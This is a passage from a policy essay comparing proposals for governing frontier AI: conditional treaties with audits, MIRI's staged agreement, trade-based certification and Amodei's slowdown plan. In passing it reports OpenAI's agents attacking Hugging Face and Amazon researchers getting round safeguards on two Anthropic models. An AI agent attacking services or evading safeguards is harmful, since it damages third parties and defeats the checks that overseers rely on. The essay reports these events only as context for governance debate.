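Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty that would set the rules now but restrict developers only when necessary. Training above a compute threshold would remain legal, but auditors would examine the model, the company's security and how the company is run. An international network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable.

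This proposal should be easier for governments to sign than MIRI's ban. A government that thinks the danger is remote can join expecting that the institutes will never order a pause, while a government that thinks the danger is close gets a body with the power to act.

It is difficult to decide when the condition has been met. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that tests cannot currently certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that cannot answer hard questions about biology probably cannot help an amateur make a biological weapon, but one that can answer them may not be much help either. Righetti suggests starting from evidence that would persuade policymakers to pause, such as a controlled trial in which amateurs attempt the task with and without the model. But developers might finish the next model before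 such a trial ends.

Suppose, as an invented example, that five of every 100 models above the threshold are dangerous, and that a test flags four of those five but also 19 of the 95 safe ones. If the institutes pause every flagged model, they will stop 19 safe models to catch four dangerous ones, and still let one through. If they pause a model only when they are sure it is dangerous, they will stop fewer safe models but miss more dangerous ones. Miotti and Wasil would instead make developers show that a model is safe before continuing. Almost nobody could do that with today's tests, so this requirement would come close to a ban.

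Letting AI safety institutes decide when to pause is also a problem. The institutes that Scholefield and colleagues list are in the United States, Canada, Britain, the EU, France, Japan and Singapore, but not in China. If a pause needed every institute's consent, the United States could block one to protect its own companies, and so could China if it joined. If a single institute could order a pause alone, it could use that power against a rival country's companies.

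National institutes are also only as independent as their governments allow. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former White House staffer who worked on the administration's AI Action Plan, reports that in 2026 senior officials fired the American institute's new head within days. The institute's staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the crisis over Anthropic's Mythos model and could not communicate with other agencies.

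Fist and colleagues favour a milder response, in which governments would define in advance the point at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If developers passed that point, governments would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. Companies would find this easier to accept than a pause, but, like any detailed rule, it would be harder to verify.

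### One stage at a time

Scher and colleagues present MIRI's draft as an end goal. Its Appendix C sets out stages leading from current conditions to the full agreement, starting with transparency and confidence-building. Governments could take the early steps without accepting the full agreement.

The draft's measures depend on one another, so some have to come before others. The order below is an inference from its articles, not MIRI's own timetable.

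| Step | What must already exist | What a government gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange information about safety and incidents | Contacts between officials | Some secrecy about failures |
| Declare chips and data centres | A national register | Secrecy about its total compute |
| Let others check the declarations | The declarations, and inspectors both sides accept | Some security at sensitive sites |
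| Cap training | Monitoring of what chips are doing | More powerful models |
| Restrict research | National agencies to police it | Some scientific freedom |

Moving in stages lets each side see whether the other keeps its word while a breach would still do little harm. If China's declared chips did not match its purchases, for example, the United States would find out before it had capped its own training. But early compliance is weak evidence of later compliance, because a state has little to gain by lying about an accident and might have a great deal to gain by secretly training a model far above a cap its rival was obeying.

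Delay is the stronger objection, and MIRI's own reasoning supports it. Scher and colleagues warn that delay gives chips time to spread, new suppliers time to appear and AI time to speed up its own development. The cap would also become less effective as algorithms improved. If the early stages took three years, even at the threefold annual rate a training run at MIRI's limit would produce a model equivalent to one that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train today, slightly above the level at which Bilge would ban training altogether. Negotiators would therefore have to keep lowering the cap before it took effect.

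### National law and market access

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes enforcing AI standards through trade restrictions, which a country can impose without a seat on an international council. Governments would set up an International AI Organization to agree minimum standards for regulating AI and check whether each country's laws and regulators met them. It would certify countries, not companies or models. Certified countries could refuse to import goods made with AI in uncertified countries or to sell those countries AI chips.

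In the stronger version, a country would have to write these trade restrictions into its own law before it could be certified. This addresses a familiar weakness of sanctions, that each government would like the others to bear the cost of imposing them. The restrictions would apply automatically when a country lost its certificate, and governments would have to act together to avoid imposing them.

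Under one proposal, each government would police its own AI companies and an international organisation would review the government, so inspectors from a rival state would not need to enter a laboratory. That should appeal to states worried about their secrets. However, the scheme relies on each state's own regulator, and it covers only civilian AI, so a secret military project would fall outside it.

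Large economies would be hard to punish. The Financial Action Task Force, one of the models for this proposal, keeps a money-laundering blacklist that governments work hard to avoid. In 2016 its reviewers gave the United States their lowest rating for its rules on revealing who owns companies, but the task force never blacklisted the country. Few countries could afford to stop buying American software or Chinese electronics over a failed AI review.

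Trager has since put forward a more modest version. In a December 2026 essay for *Foreign Affairs*, he sees little hope for now of a binding US–Chinese treaty on the pace of AI, and proposes a dedicated international standards body modelled on the boards that govern global finance. The Basel Committee, for example, writes standards for banks and has no legal power, but its members put those standards into their own law.

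Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr want middle powers to act without waiting for the United States or China. They suggest that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil, together with the EU, admit to their markets only AI products that have passed agreed tests and independent audits, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). American companies want those customers, so the requirement could change what they sell. It would have less effect on models that companies keep for their own research, where the most dangerous work might happen.

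These schemes need national laws worth certifying. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, part of a Just Security series, Martin and Kelly (2026) maintain that governments can constrain the development and deployment of advanced AI in ways that others can verify, report and independently audit. If so, a certifier would not have to take a country's word that its regulators were doing their job. The objection is that the quality of an audit depends on the auditor's access, and a foreign certifier would get less access than a domestic regulator.

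The United States already has parts of such a system. Tam notes in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that New York's law on advanced AI takes effect in January 2027 and that Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) proposes a federal agency to review the security of advanced models, with allies eventually recognising one another's reviews. Rasser expects critics to say the industry would capture the agency, and replies that the existing arrangement is worse. In June 2026, Amazon's researchers reportedly found a way round the safeguards on two Anthropic models, and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary. Within about a day, the government issued an order that took both models offline worldwide, without publishing its evidence.

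Congress would probably have to override President Trump's veto to pass a strong federal law. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, calculates that an override takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. The Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives in the new Congress, so they would need the votes of 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

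### Amodei's plan and the problem of China

Amodei published the first version of his plan in September 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down: AI has begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers spend it on safety.

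His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access, like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and its training;
- companies in democratic countries agree safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with governments' help where the law makes this difficult;
- democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

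Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) specified that the international step meant seeking coordination with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls". Amodei welcomed the new US–Chinese incident channel but still called a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first.

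Most of the November essay is about American law. Amodei wants compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successors. He would also let the government block a model whose safeguards were inadequate for its abilities. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he wants to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, end remote access to data centres from there, and do more to prevent the theft or copying of American models.

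He wants both export controls and a deal because American companies' lead over China limits how long they can slow down. If China neither slows down nor depends on copying American models, it gets a month closer for every month they give up, and it overtakes them once the delay exceeds their lead. MIRI put that lead at around six months in late 2025, so a delay of one or two years requires either a much longer lead or Chinese restraint.

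Efforts to extend the lead make that restraint harder to get. Chen reports in *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI* that the state-backed Global Times called Amodei's September essay a "Cold War playbook" meant to hold back China's AI and shut China out of global governance. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should threaten to throttle trade to get mutual limits. Like the sanctions on Iran, such pressure gives Beijing a reason to agree only if it expects relief in return.

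Tighter controls carry other risks. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* points out that China could restrict exports of rare earths, and that American data centres use many Chinese components. China is also spending heavily to make its own chips. The more it succeeds, the less the United States and its allies can use the supply chain to track chips, and most verification plans depend on that tracking.

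Amodei's American critics disagree about whether his slowdown goes too far or not far enough. Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Leavy (2026) takes Trump's side in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. By contrast, Bauschard (2026) argues in *The Race to What?* that the danger of a Chinese lead is "more asserted than demonstrated", and asks how a small advantage in models would become military dominance when factories, energy and alliances also matter. If Bauschard is right, the United States could safely slow down for longer than its lead lasts.

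The blog post *Silly* (2026) quotes Amodei's hope that Trump and Xi would agree not to use AI to develop biological weapons, with a joint speed limit on AI as a harder, longer-term aim. The blogger objects that nobody could detect a breach behind a laboratory's sealed networks. That is a serious problem for a ban on one use of AI, because that use might need only a few chips, but less so for a limit on the largest training runs, because others can find the data centres.

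Other critics want a ban. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna called for an end to self-improving AI and for criminal penalties. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Without an international agreement, an American ban would reach the same limit as Amodei's slowdown, but sooner, because it would use up the American lead faster.

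### Do soft starts harden?

All these plans begin with mild measures, and enforcement advocates fear that governments would go no further. But a voluntary scheme can quickly become compulsory, as events in Washington in 2026 show. In June, Trump ordered officials to design a framework for developers to voluntarily give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. Days later the Commerce Department issued its order against the two Anthropic models, and OpenAI soon limited the release of its next model at the government's request. The Center for American Progress calls the result "de facto licensing".

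Like California's law, this depended on a kind of power that no international body has over states. It also produced no published rule, which shows that a soft start can lead to coercion without leading to law. According to Hyperdimensional, not even the administration knew what a company had to do to get approval. De Mooy (2026) warns in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that this informal process could become permanent without published criteria.

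By contrast, there is still no global treaty on forests. Many governments wanted one at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, but they could not agree and instead adopted a statement of principles with "non-legally binding" in its title. The UN General Assembly adopted another non-binding text in 2007. The principles may not have prevented a treaty, since the disagreements that blocked one in 1992 persisted, but they gave governments a text to cite while they kept talking.

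It is too early to know how the White House accord will turn out. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* already dismisses it as self-regulation and gives a reason waiting could make binding rules harder to pass. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable. Each year, a company with such commitments has more to lose from a limit on training, as do its investors.

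Negotiators could make a soft start less likely to stall by writing the next stage and its date into the first agreement. The stronger version of Trager and colleagues' proposal does something similar with trade restrictions. Governments could still stop the next stage, but only by acting together and in public.
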